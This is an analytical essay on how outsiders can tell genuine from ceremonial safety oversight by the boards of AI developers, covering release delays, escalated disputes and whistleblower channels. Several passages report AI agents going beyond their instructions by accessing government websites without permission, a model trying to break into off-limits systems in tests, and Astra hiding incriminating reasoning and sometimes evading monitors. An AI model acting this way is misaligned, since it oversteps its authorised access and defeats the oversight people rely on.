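Even a sign of oversight that burdens the company, such as delaying a release, can be just for show. Suppose one model in five is dangerous enough to need a delay. A genuine committee delays 80% of the dangerous models and, because it sometimes errs, 5% of the safe ones, which adds up to one release in five. A ceremonial committee that has learned that delays look good can match that rate by delaying one release in five at random.

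Counting delays would never separate these committees, because the likelihood ratio is 1, but matching the delays to the test results would. A delay to a dangerous model has a ratio of 4 (0.8 against 0.2), and a delay to a safe one has a ratio of 0.25 (0.05 against 0.2). An outsider therefore has to know what the directors knew about each model. A committee that lets a safe model through promptly also deserves some credit, although people are unlikely to notice.

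### Who can check, and who chooses what to show

A company's statements about its board are more credible when outsiders can demand the underlying records and punish a lie. OpenAI's spokesperson said that its review of the Hugging Face attack had the SSC's oversight, but the company could have said the same if the committee were ceremonial. Anthropic's description of its safety committee in a stock market prospectus deserves more trust than the same words in a blog post, because investors can sue over a false prospectus. But the prospectus would establish only that the committee exists.

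True statements can mislead too, if the company selects them. Suppose a ceremonial committee demands a change in 5% of its reviews and a genuine one does so in 25%. If an outsider picks a review at random, a genuine committee is five times as likely as a ceremonial one to have demanded a change in it. But if each company holds 20 reviews and publicises the one that makes its committee look strictest, 99.7% of genuine committees will have a demand for change to show, and so will 64% of ceremonial ones. The ratio drops from 5 to about 1.6.

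In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made a hopeful argument that companies can't conceal their weaknesses for long by staying silent. For example, five companies might have boards that deserve marks of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Outsiders at first assume that any silent company is average, at 60, so the companies with 80 and 100 publish proof of their marks. The average of those still silent is now 40, so the company with 60 publishes too. That lowers the average to 30, so the company with 40 publishes, and only the worst company stays silent. Outsiders can then treat silence as evidence that a board deserves the lowest mark.

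This unravelling requires that companies can prove their marks with little difficulty or risk, and that outsiders know each company has something to disclose. Neither condition holds very well for AI developers. Minutes of a safety discussion can contain trade secrets, security weaknesses or details useful to someone building a weapon, and lawyers worry about how a plaintiff might use them. Outsiders also cannot assume that a company has a delay to disclose, because it may never have needed to delay a model.

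Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, declined in 2025 to say whether it had ever halted a release. How much his silence should count against the committee depends on how willing OpenAI would be to reveal a halt. The table assumes that half of genuine committees and a tenth of ceremonial ones have initiated a delay. If companies revealed 90% of such delays, silence would have a likelihood ratio of 0.60 and lower the probability of genuine oversight from 50% to 38%. If they revealed only 20%, the ratio would be 0.92 and the probability would fall only to 48%. The second case seems closer to the truth for now because no rule requires OpenAI to report how the committee uses its powers, though silence would become informative if one did.

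### Signs from one source are not independent

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several weak signs can overstate the evidence when the signs are not independent. Suppose a company's annual safety report contains three encouraging facts about its board, each of which would appear for 80 in 100 genuine boards and 40 in 100 ceremonial ones. Each fact has a ratio of 2, so three independent facts would have a combined ratio of 8 and raise an even chance that the board is genuine to 89%. But the same managers chose all three. If companies that include the first fact also include each of the others 95% of the time when the board is genuine and 90% of the time when it is ceremonial, the combined ratio is only about 2.2. The chance then rises to 69%, compared with 67% from the first fact alone.

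OpenAI's 90% score, the powers listed in California's memorandum and Kolter's description of his committee's authority all concern what the SSC may do, so adding them together would count one committee's powers three times.

Evidence against a board needs the same care. The report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed employees' warnings about security appeared in the New York Times, Business Standard and a Chinese summary, but all three accounts came from one newspaper's reporting.

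## What do delayed and restricted releases show?

In 2025 Zico Kolter declined to say whether the Safety and Security Committee had ever delayed a model. He answered under oath in May 2026, as a witness in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission. Lopatto and Field (2026) quoted him in The Verge as saying that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". According to the transcript, cited by Not For Private Gain, Kolter also testified that the committee's requests for information before its final review had led to many other delays, and that it had met no pushback.

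### What is missing from Kolter's testimony

This testimony is the best direct evidence that directors have affected when OpenAI releases its models. It helped OpenAI's defence, but lying under oath is a crime and Musk's lawyers had a strong incentive to find errors in it. Under the invented figures used earlier for a committee that initiates a delay, the testimony would raise the probability of genuine oversight from 50% to 83%.

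That is probably too generous, because the public still doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, what OpenAI changed as a result, or how many reviews ended without a delay.

The reasons matter because the committee doesn't deal only with catastrophic risk. In an interview that Fortune (2025) published, Kolter said it covers the "entire swath of safety and security issues", including chatbots that could harm people's mental health. Delaying a model for that reason could be a good decision, but outsiders couldn't infer much from it about how the committee would handle a model that could help design a pathogen. The dates matter too, because Kolter had already chaired the committee for more than a year when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, so both requests may predate the committee's present legal powers.

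The absence of pushback may mean that managers accepted the committee's authority, but they may also have wanted the delays anyway or found them too short to argue about. A record of managers objecting and then complying would be better evidence of the committee's authority than a record of easy agreement, because a committee that asks for something expensive will usually hear some objections.

### Why a strict board may veto very little

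Managers who expect a safety committee to refuse a release will fix the model before submitting it, or never submit it at all. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. The number of releases a committee has blocked can therefore understate its influence.

Suppose a company submits 20 models to its board for approval, and some are unfit for release. The board vetoes the unfit models it catches and approves the rest. The figures below are invented.

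| Board | Submitted models that are unfit | Unfit models caught | Expected vetoes | Expected unfit releases | Chance of no vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, and managers know it | 2% | 90% | 0.36 | 0.04 | 70% |
| Ceremonial | 20% | 5% | 0.2 | 3.8 | 82% |
| Strict, but managers don't know it yet | 20% | 90% | 3.6 | 0.4 | 2% |

The ceremonial board lets through 95 times as many unfit models as the feared one, but their expected numbers of vetoes are almost the same. The chance of no vetoes is 70% under the feared board and 82% under the ceremonial one, a likelihood ratio of about 0.85. A record of no vetoes would therefore lower an even chance that the board is the feared one only to 46%. The same record would nearly rule out a strict board that managers had not yet learned to anticipate. A new committee that is strict should therefore veto several models early on and fewer later,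 but a committee that is becoming less willing to use its veto would show the same decline.

The same model can be applied to Kolter's two formal requests if each counts as a veto. If the committee had reviewed 20 AI models, exactly two vetoes would be 2.8 times as probable under the feared board as under the ceremonial one, and 11 times as probable under the strict board that managers didn't yet anticipate. If it had reviewed 60, two vetoes would still be twice as probable under the feared board as under the ceremonial one. But they would be about 170 times less probable under the unanticipated strict board than under the ceremonial one, because a strict board facing that many bad proposals should have vetoed about eleven. Outsiders could therefore learn a lot from the number of reviews, which OpenAI could disclose without revealing anything sensitive.

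Even a complete count could not distinguish a board that managers fear from a ceremonial one whose managers happen to be careful. Outsiders would need evidence of what managers did because of the board. An email saying that a launch plan had to change because the committee would never accept it would be stronger evidence than several vetoes. Some of the delays that followed the committee's requests for data might be too, if managers used the time to fix something. A delay spent looking for a missing document would show only that the paperwork was slow.

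### Who asked for the delay?

The delays that AI developers have announced come with more detail than the two Kolter described. But the companies have generally presented them as management decisions, so their value as evidence about directors is much less clear.

In June 2025 Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's planned open-weight model, which anyone could download and run. He hinted that the team had found something "unexpected and quite amazing", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. In July he postponed it again, this time for more safety tests. Extra caution made sense because a developer can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it. But the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a strong competitor, Kimi K2, hours before the second announcement. Samaa TV quoted Aidan Clark, who led the project, as wanting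 a model to be proud of "along every axis", which could cover both safety and quality. This delay may have resulted from one of the committee's two formal requests, but neither Altman nor Clark attributed it to the committee.

Anyone counting such events should also check how a database classifies them. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) classified the July postponement as an "AI hazard", on the grounds that the planned release could plausibly have led to harm. A developer that postponed more models for testing could therefore appear to create more hazards.

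The best-documented delay involved Astra, OpenAI's next major model. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. A model can reach this threshold by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and building working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

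OpenAI had also responded to the attack on Hugging Face by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and the largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

OpenAI published posts about Astra on August 7, August 18, September 1 and September 3, and none of them mentions the SSC. The delay is therefore mainly evidence about OpenAI's managers. They may have delayed Astra because they expected the committee to insist on it, but confirming that would require emails or minutes.

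On September 28 OpenAI held back an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised concerns, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The new version was more persistent in completing tasks. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) quoted the company's explanation that it had fallen short on "staying within scope and authorization". The previous week OpenAI had paused training its latest models again, Yonhap's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) reported, just after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. The GPT-6.1 decision is encouraging, since the New York Times had described executives putting the release schedule ahead of employees' warnings earlier in the year. It suggests that staff concerns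 can now stop a release, but it doesn't show whether any director was involved.

Requests to delay or restrict a release sometimes come from outside the company. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let the government approve access customer by customer. Complying with such a request shows only that a company listens to the government. In Astra's case, by contrast, a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans to delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

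### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Claude Mythos model to the public because the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

The case for restricting access to Claude Mythos was strong. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 critical vulnerabilities, according to Leodex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*, and Anthropic expected competitors to release comparable models within 6 to 12 months. A temporary restriction could therefore do lasting good even if it only gave defenders a head start.

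Within weeks, it became less clear who was responsible for the restriction. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that Anthropic wanted to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120, but the White House opposed this on security grounds. The decision in April is therefore evidence about Anthropic, but the continued restriction in May is at least partly evidence about the government. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations and expected to release models of the same class to customers within weeks, once it had completed the safeguards.

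The Long-Term Benefit Trust can't veto a release, but if its trustees encouraged the restriction, that would be a good sign that they follow decisions about individual models. To credit them with the outcome, we would also need to know whether executives had planned a wider release before the trustees spoke up, since management can easily accept advice to do what it already intends to do.

### Compute, publicity and competition

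A company can delay a model for a real safety reason and also benefit commercially. The commercial benefit doesn't disprove the safety reason, but it makes the delay weaker evidence of effective board oversight, because it would also make a company with ceremonial oversight more likely to delay.

The earlier figures of 50% for genuine committees and 10% for ceremonial ones give a ratio of 5. If a shortage of computing power independently made 40% of companies delay, whatever their boards were like, and those companies all cited safety, the probability of a delay would rise to 70% with genuine oversight and 46% with ceremonial oversight. The ratio would fall to about 1.5.

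Compute was scarce at OpenAI. According to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan about a week after Astra's launch because existing users needed the capacity. A company that can't serve many more customers loses less by making them wait. Nolan (2026) suggested that Mythos, too, may have been too expensive to offer widely. Early estimates suggested that Anthropic could charge participants about five times as much for Mythos as for its previous model, Opus, although the company had promised to cover the first $100 million of their costs.

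The compute explanation fits OpenAI's August pause less well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring required about 20% more computing power on top of what the monitored models were using. A company that was only trying to save chips would be unlikely to add such monitoring.

Another possibility is that the training had gone badly. Reporting on OpenAI's pause, the Chinese business outlet Yicai relayed online speculation that "paused for safety" could become a standard excuse for disappointing training runs, since outsiders can't easily tell the difference. Astra's strong performance at launch makes this unlikely for the main model, but the larger run that OpenAI put on hold could still have gone badly.

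Publicity is harder to dismiss as a motive, because announcing that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its capability. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* reported that when Astra came out, Altman told customers they would find it "worth the wait". OpenAI announced the GPT-6.1 delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when looking responsible was especially useful. But Altman was also due to open the company's developer conference that day, and having no new model to present there was awkward. Publicity is a much weaker explanation for the SSC's two formal requests, since OpenAI got no credit for them until Kolter testified.

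A company usually loses more by delaying when it has competitors, which makes the delay more credible evidence of its board's oversight. When OpenAI paused training in August, its investors were already disappointed that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's, Yicai noted. A company loses less if its rivals slow down too. By then, both companies were limiting or slowing some releases and had signed a joint letter about "pacing", although neither was stopping, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September, Altman discussed a coordinated pause with OpenAI's staff. Such a pause might well make the world safer than a pause by one company would, but it would be weaker evidence about each company's board because each would give up less by joining.

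### What would make a delay informative?

A delay would be much harder for a ceremonial committee to imitate if it involved a reason recorded beforehand, a stated condition for release, a change made during the delay, and a loss to the company. There is enough public information about Astra to check all four.

Astra does best on the first. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and last revised it in April 2025, so it could not have chosen the Critical threshold to justify this delay. A company looking for an excuse would find it easier to announce a vague concern.

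OpenAI set no equally clear condition for ending the delay. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the framework was supposed to specify safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level. OpenAI had not updated the framework when Astra reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the company's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI had chosen many of those safeguards after seeing how capable the model was, so the same people could set the standard and decide that they had met it. OpenAI's later promise to resume training only when "confident" in additional safeguards has the same weakness. A developer can't foresee every danger three years ahead, but even a condition written in August would have been useful if OpenAI had published it before running the final tests.

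During the delay, OpenAI isolated risky work from the internet, extended its monitoring and limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. But its published test results compare Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so they don't measure what the delay achieved. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving prohibited cyber help, against 59% for Sol. In simulated tests based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into off-limits systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. Some or all of that improvement may have existed before August 7. Test results for Astra from the start and end of the delay would show how much the extra weeks contributed.

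OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it was better behaved overall. That may have been right, but a safety committee should have a view on this kind of trade-off, and the SSC's view is unknown.

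Outside experts also disagreed about how much the August measures would achieve. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, thought they were probably enough for the current generation of agents if OpenAI implemented them well. But Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warned that "pacing buys time, not safety". Both comments appear in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. According to Fortune (2026), the new protocols were difficult to judge before OpenAI released the technical details of the attack.

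The cost of the Astra delay is the vaguest of the four details. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no dollar figure. It had set no public release date for Astra, so outsiders can't work out how long the delay was. Altman said the training pause would affect later launches but not those expected soon. The original dates of those later launches are also secret.

The SSC could provide these details for its own two requests without publishing security flaws or model designs. Suppose its minutes showed that in January it set a limit on how often a model may follow instructions to attack a computer system. A model planned for release on March 1 exceeded the limit, so the committee asked for a delay. Engineers retrained the model, it came in under the limit on a repeat test, and the company released it on March 22. A ceremonial committee would struggle to produce that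 record, because it would have had to set the limit before knowing whether the company's next model would exceed it.

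## What do escalated disagreements show?

Deciding whether a new AI model is safe enough to release usually takes judgement, because test results conflict and experts weigh them differently. Capable people making twenty such decisions will sometimes disagree. If a company's records show that everyone agreed every time, some objections probably went unrecorded.

### How suspicious is constant agreement?

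Suppose eight specialists review each release, and each has a 5% chance of thinking the company should wait. If they judge independently, all eight approve a given release 66% of the time, but the chance that all eight approve 20 releases in a row is about 1 in 3,700.

Colleagues see the same results and talk to each other, so their objections tend to cluster on the same releases. Suppose that at a company that lets objections through, somebody objects to one release in ten. The chance of 20 reviews without an objection is then 12%. If fear or poor reporting suppresses nine objections in ten, the chance is 82%. The likelihood ratio is about 0.15, so this record would lower an even chance that the company lets objections through to 13%. These figures are invented, but the record counts against the company whether objections are independent or clustered.

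Directors should hear fewer objections than the specialists do, because staff and managers can properly settle most of them. If only one objection in five deserves the directors' attention, the chance that they hear none in 20 reviews is 67% at the open company and 96% at the other company, a ratio of about 0.7. Someone who learns that directors have never heard an objection should therefore look at the reviews below board level, which at OpenAI are those of the Safety Advisory Group.

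### How often boards oppose the chief executive

Researchers rarely get to read board minutes, but Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What do boards really do?*, used them to study eleven companies in which the Israeli government held large stakes. According to the working paper of the same title (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011), they had a year of uncensored minutes from each company, covering 155 board meetings, 247 committee meetings and 2,459 decisions or updates.

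| What the board did | How often |
|---|---|
| Partly or wholly rejected the chief executive's proposal | 2.5% of decisions |
| Voted without unanimity | 3.3% of decisions |
| Asked for more information or a later update | 8% of items |
| Took an initiative of its own | 8.1% of items |
| Had more than one option to choose from | 1% of items |
| Opposed the chief executive, asked for more or took an initiative | 63% of meetings |

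A board with these habits has a 60% chance of making 20 decisions without opposing the chief executive, and a 28% chance of making 50. Its chance of getting through 20 items without asking for more information is 19%, falling to 1.5% for 50 items. A safety committee that never overrules management may therefore be ordinary, but one that never asks for more information would be unusual even among state-owned companies. OpenAI's SSC seems to pass this easy test, since Kolter testified about its requests for information.

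The comparison is rough. The Israeli boards spent much of their time on budgets, contracts and formalities, so a committee that reviews only dangerous technology would probably disagree more often. Government ministers chose the directors, who mostly earned between $185 and $350 a meeting. The chief executive attended nearly every meeting, which may have discouraged frankness. The minutes also leave out private conversations in which an executive might have dropped a proposal that directors disliked.

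In at least two cases, the minutes showed that the board had forced out a chief executive. Nothing in the public record indicated this, so outsiders would have missed the most serious disagreement a board can have with management.

### Why employees keep quiet

Directors can't resolve a dispute that nobody brings to them. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 people in industries such as consulting, finance and the media. Of these, 85% had at some time felt unable to raise an important concern with their boss. They feared being seen as troublemakers or damaging a relationship they needed. Roughly a quarter thought speaking up would achieve nothing. The sample is small, but it suggests that silence is common in ordinary offices even without threats.

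Some employers have also used contracts to discourage public complaints. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it. If people who left before the change made no public complaints, that is only weak evidence that they had none.

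### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board disagreed very visibly with management in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. Its stated reason was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Tasha McCauley, a director who voted to dismiss him, gave more detail in testimony for *Musk v. Altman*. According to Piedmont Exedra, she described resistance to oversight, lies and "repeated crisis events", and said the directors doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them.

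Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board had been extremely concerned that ChatGPT was released in 2022 without any communication with the board. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) notes that Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, which is a reason to treat her testimony with caution. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that Altman testified that there had been misunderstandings and that he was "not trying to deceive the Board".

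The later review did not attribute the dismissal to safety worries, but candour still matters to safety oversight because directors get most of their information from management. The 2023 board was willing to act on its distrust but did much worse at persuading the people whose cooperation it needed. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had at times deceived her and had set executives against one another. She still wanted him to stay, and pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she feared that OpenAI would collapse. The directors might have won her over by giving examples with dates, since she shared some of their complaints. Instead, Altman returned within days, and McCauley resigned.

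In her most serious testimony, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board, a staff body that reviewed models before release. She did not believe him. If her account is right, an executive removed a safeguard by making a false statement, or nearly did. To judge the board of directors, an outsider would need to know whether any director knew about this at the time, which is less clear.

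Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further when he questioned David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert paid by Musk's side. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. That is the right standard because it doesn't depend on the outcome, but Schizer was answering a hypothetical question and could not confirm that the events had happened.

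Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that over time the company dissolved both that team, which prepared for the risks of highly capable AI, and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping such AI under human control. She could have looked for another job at the company, but she left because she saw none that would let her continue the work. She also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return had less safety experience than those they replaced. Closing a team can be a reasonable way to reorganise research, but it can also reduce disputes by removing the people most likely to start them. A board that counts only formal objections would see fewer disputes as an improvement.

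The trial did not settle whether Altman had misled the directors or whether any model had skipped a safety review. On May 18, 2026, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had filed his claims too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the case. Musk said he would appeal. Because the claims failed on timing, OpenAI's supporters can't fairly cite the verdict as a finding that the witnesses were wrong. The company's critics have sworn testimony, which is better evidence than rumour, but no court has found that testimony to be true.

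### Three dismissed researchers write to the committee

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On October 8, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they published a letter to the SSC and two other safety bodies. They wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak, and that nobody at OpenAI could now be sure what conduct the company allowed.

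The three cases differ:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, one of the outside organisations that examined the Hugging Face attack. He said that OpenAI had told him, verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. The letter describes a situation without precedent in which OpenAI was still writing its policies.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable by human or automated monitors. He said that he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents, kept his managers informed and discussed the work with executives and board members.
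- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. By her account, she asked the IT department to remove it, the department failed to do so, and she reported herself within minutes of opening a sensitive message by accident.

OpenAI rejected this version. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported that the company said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not specify the violations or link the dismissals to METR.

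OpenAI has a legitimate interest in enforcing such rules. Details of an unreleased model or a security weakness could help an attacker, and safety researchers should not be exempt. The company was also still acting on some internal warnings, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 because of researchers' concerns. But the policies covering the same conduct can't have been both "clear" and still being written, and dated documents could resolve the contradiction. Investigators could also compare these cases with how the company treated staff outside the safety teams who had mishandled equally sensitive information. If those people kept their jobs, the company's explanation would look much weaker.

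If Balesni discussed his work with board members, they can confirm or deny that he had support for it. The SSC could then reach its own view without relying on management's investigation. The researchers had asked the committee for three things: that OpenAI keep its promise to give outside evaluators lasting access, avoid changes that make models harder to monitor, and set clear rules for working with outside safety groups. If the committee answered each request with reasons, outsiders could assess its reasoning even if it refused all three.

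The dismissals could discourage reports even if OpenAI's account is correct, because colleagues respond to what they think happened. Suppose each person who notices a danger has a 60% chance of reporting it, and fear cuts that to 20%. If five people notice the danger, the chance that at least one reports it falls from 99% to 67%. If only one person notices, it falls from 60% to 20%. Fear is therefore most damaging when only one or two specialists can recognise a problem, which is often true of new AI models.

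### Formal routes to the directors

A company can give employees a way to raise concerns when their manager doesn't want to hear them. In the October 2024 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that staff could anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the policy. It said it would protect people who made reports, investigate the reports, and create a way to report the officer's own conduct to one or more directors. The officer also had to tell the board about breaches that posed a catastrophic risk. The company promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

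For most complaints, the officer thus decides whether the directors hear about them. The direct route to the directors is meant for complaints about the officer, so the channel is weak if the officer sincerely underestimates a problem. There is little public evidence about how the channel works in practice. When Anthropic published the 2024 policy, it admitted to minor lapses in following the previous version, but it presented them as findings from its own review rather than from employees' reports.

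California law now requires something similar. SB 53's whistleblower provisions cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the statute. They can report to the state's Attorney General, to federal authorities, or to a manager or colleague with the authority to investigate, but the provisions do not list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

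If such an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This standard is hard to meet, so a vague explanation for the dismissal is risky.

The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and the company's responses with their officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. Directors who receive these reports can't later claim that nobody told them. But because the law requires every large developer to share the reports, their delivery is weak evidence of genuine oversight compared with how the directors respond.

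A quarterly report could also arrive far too late in an emergency like the attack on Hugging Face. The provisions leave out many engineers who might see a problem while doing other work.

### What to look for in a dispute

From 2027 the Attorney General must publish anonymised, combined figures on employees' reports each year. As with near misses, a low number will not necessarily be good news. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson found higher rates of detected medication errors in better-run hospital nursing teams, although she had expected them to make fewer errors. The likely reason was that their nurses felt safer admitting mistakes. A developer with many safety reports may likewise have employees who feel safe speaking up, or it may have a chief executive whom nobody trusts. Few reports could come from agreement or from fear. The count therefore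 has a likelihood ratio close to 1 unless someone also knows how willing employees are to speak.

Public resignations are stronger evidence that internal routes have failed, at least in the opinion of the person leaving. When Jan Leike resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety work in May 2024, he wrote that he had disagreed with its leadership about priorities "for quite some time". Fortune (2024) reported that the SSC, which OpenAI created later that month, would include Altman. An employee with a complaint about Altman's priorities would have had to bring it to a committee he sat on. Altman left the committee that September.

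But a resignation doesn't prove that nobody listened. Leadership had evidently heard Leike's objections and decided against him, which might have been a mistake or a reasonable difference of opinion. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over what he saw as a reckless race between it and OpenAI (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). A channel for reporting breaches of a safety policy could hardly have resolved that complaint, because a company can race without breaching its policy.

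The most useful thing to know about a dispute is how the board resolved it. Suppose a researcher objects that a model's safety tests missed a dangerous ability. The directors might order another test and delay the release until they see the result. Or they might hear the researcher out, consult an independent expert and approve the release for stated reasons. Either response would be good evidence of genuine oversight, so directors don't need to side with the person who objects. Directors on a ceremonial committee would more likely thank the researcher and refer the matter back to the managers who had dismissed it.

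Written reasons make it possible to tell these responses apart later. They should describe the objection in terms its author would accept, the evidence the directors considered, and what would change the directors' minds. If the directors write them before anyone knows how the model behaves, hindsight can't influence them. Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, sought similar information from Altman in September, asking when the SSC first learned of the agents' break-ins and whether the company or its board had ever rejected or failed to carry out the committee's recommendations. A list of rejected recommendations with the reasons for each rejection would reveal far more than a statement that the committee and management work well together.

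How a company treats the person who objected also matters. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, has said that he gave directors a memo criticising the company's security after a serious incident. He says OpenAI reprimanded him for taking the memo to the board and later told him that doing so had contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI accused him of leaking information and has denied that his security concerns led to the dismissal. In his case and those of the three researchers in 2026, the company cites the handling of information and the employee suspects another reason. Four disputed cases can't establish retaliation, but they justify a review by someone who doesn't report to management.

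Suppose, for illustration, that 90 in 100 people who take an objection to a genuine board still have a comparable job at the company a year later, compared with 60 in 100 where the board is ceremonial. Starting from an even chance that oversight is genuine, an objector keeping such a job would raise that chance to 60% (a likelihood ratio of 1.5), and losing it would lower the chance to 20% (a ratio of 0.25). One departure may have an innocent explanation, so it is better to follow everyone who raised a serious objection over several years, including those who lost the argument and stayed. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. Whether they still have the same work and access to information in late 2027 will be better evidence about Anthropic than his resignation was.

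## What does direct access between safety staff and directors show?

Directors depend on managers for most of what they know about safety, so bad news can fail to reach them. Suppose a worrying test result has to pass through four people to reach the board, and each passes it on 80% of the time. The board will hear about it only 41% of the time. If directors also have a separate route to the safety staff, and that route alone would deliver the result 30% of the time, the figure rises to 59%. But this gain depends on the second route being independent. If a researcher needs a manager's permission to use it, the same manager may block the result on both routes.

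### Four kinds of access

Direct access can mean several different arrangements, and a company may have one without the others.

- A reporting line makes the head of safety answer to the directors, who then control that person's appointment, pay and dismissal. Its main benefit is protection against retaliation.
- In a private session, directors meet the head of safety with no executives in the room. Audit committees commonly meet outside accountants this way. If the session happens at every board meeting, nobody has to alert the chief executive by asking for one.
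- A right to question any employee lets directors go past the head of safety to the person who ran the test. It works only if they know whom to ask.
- Staff and a budget of its own give the board people who can read test results, notice what a summary leaves out and work out whom to question. This costs the most, but directors who work a few days a month probably need it the most.

A head of safety can formally report to the board and still depend on the chief executive for money, computing power and invitations to important meetings.

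### Risk officers in the banking crisis

Nobody has compared the safety records of AI developers whose safety staff have direct access to directors with the records of those whose staff don't. The closest evidence comes from banks, which also face rare and very large losses. Many banks employ a chief risk officer to oversee risk across the whole bank, and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 exposed the banks that had taken on too much risk.

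Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, recorded how American banks had organised risk management in 2006, then followed their share prices from July 2007 to December 2008. They had basic data on 372 banks but information on reporting lines for only 85, most of them large. Shares in those 85 banks lost 26% on average. After allowing for size, capital and other differences, banks whose risk officer reported to the board did about 24 percentage points better than banks where no risk officer reported to either the board or the chief executive. Banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did about 28 points worse.

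These effects are very large, but only seven banks had the first arrangement and six had the second. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 7 to 41 points for the benefit of reporting to the board, and from almost nothing to about 55 points for the harm of reporting to the chief executive. With so few banks, one or two unusual ones could account for much of the result.

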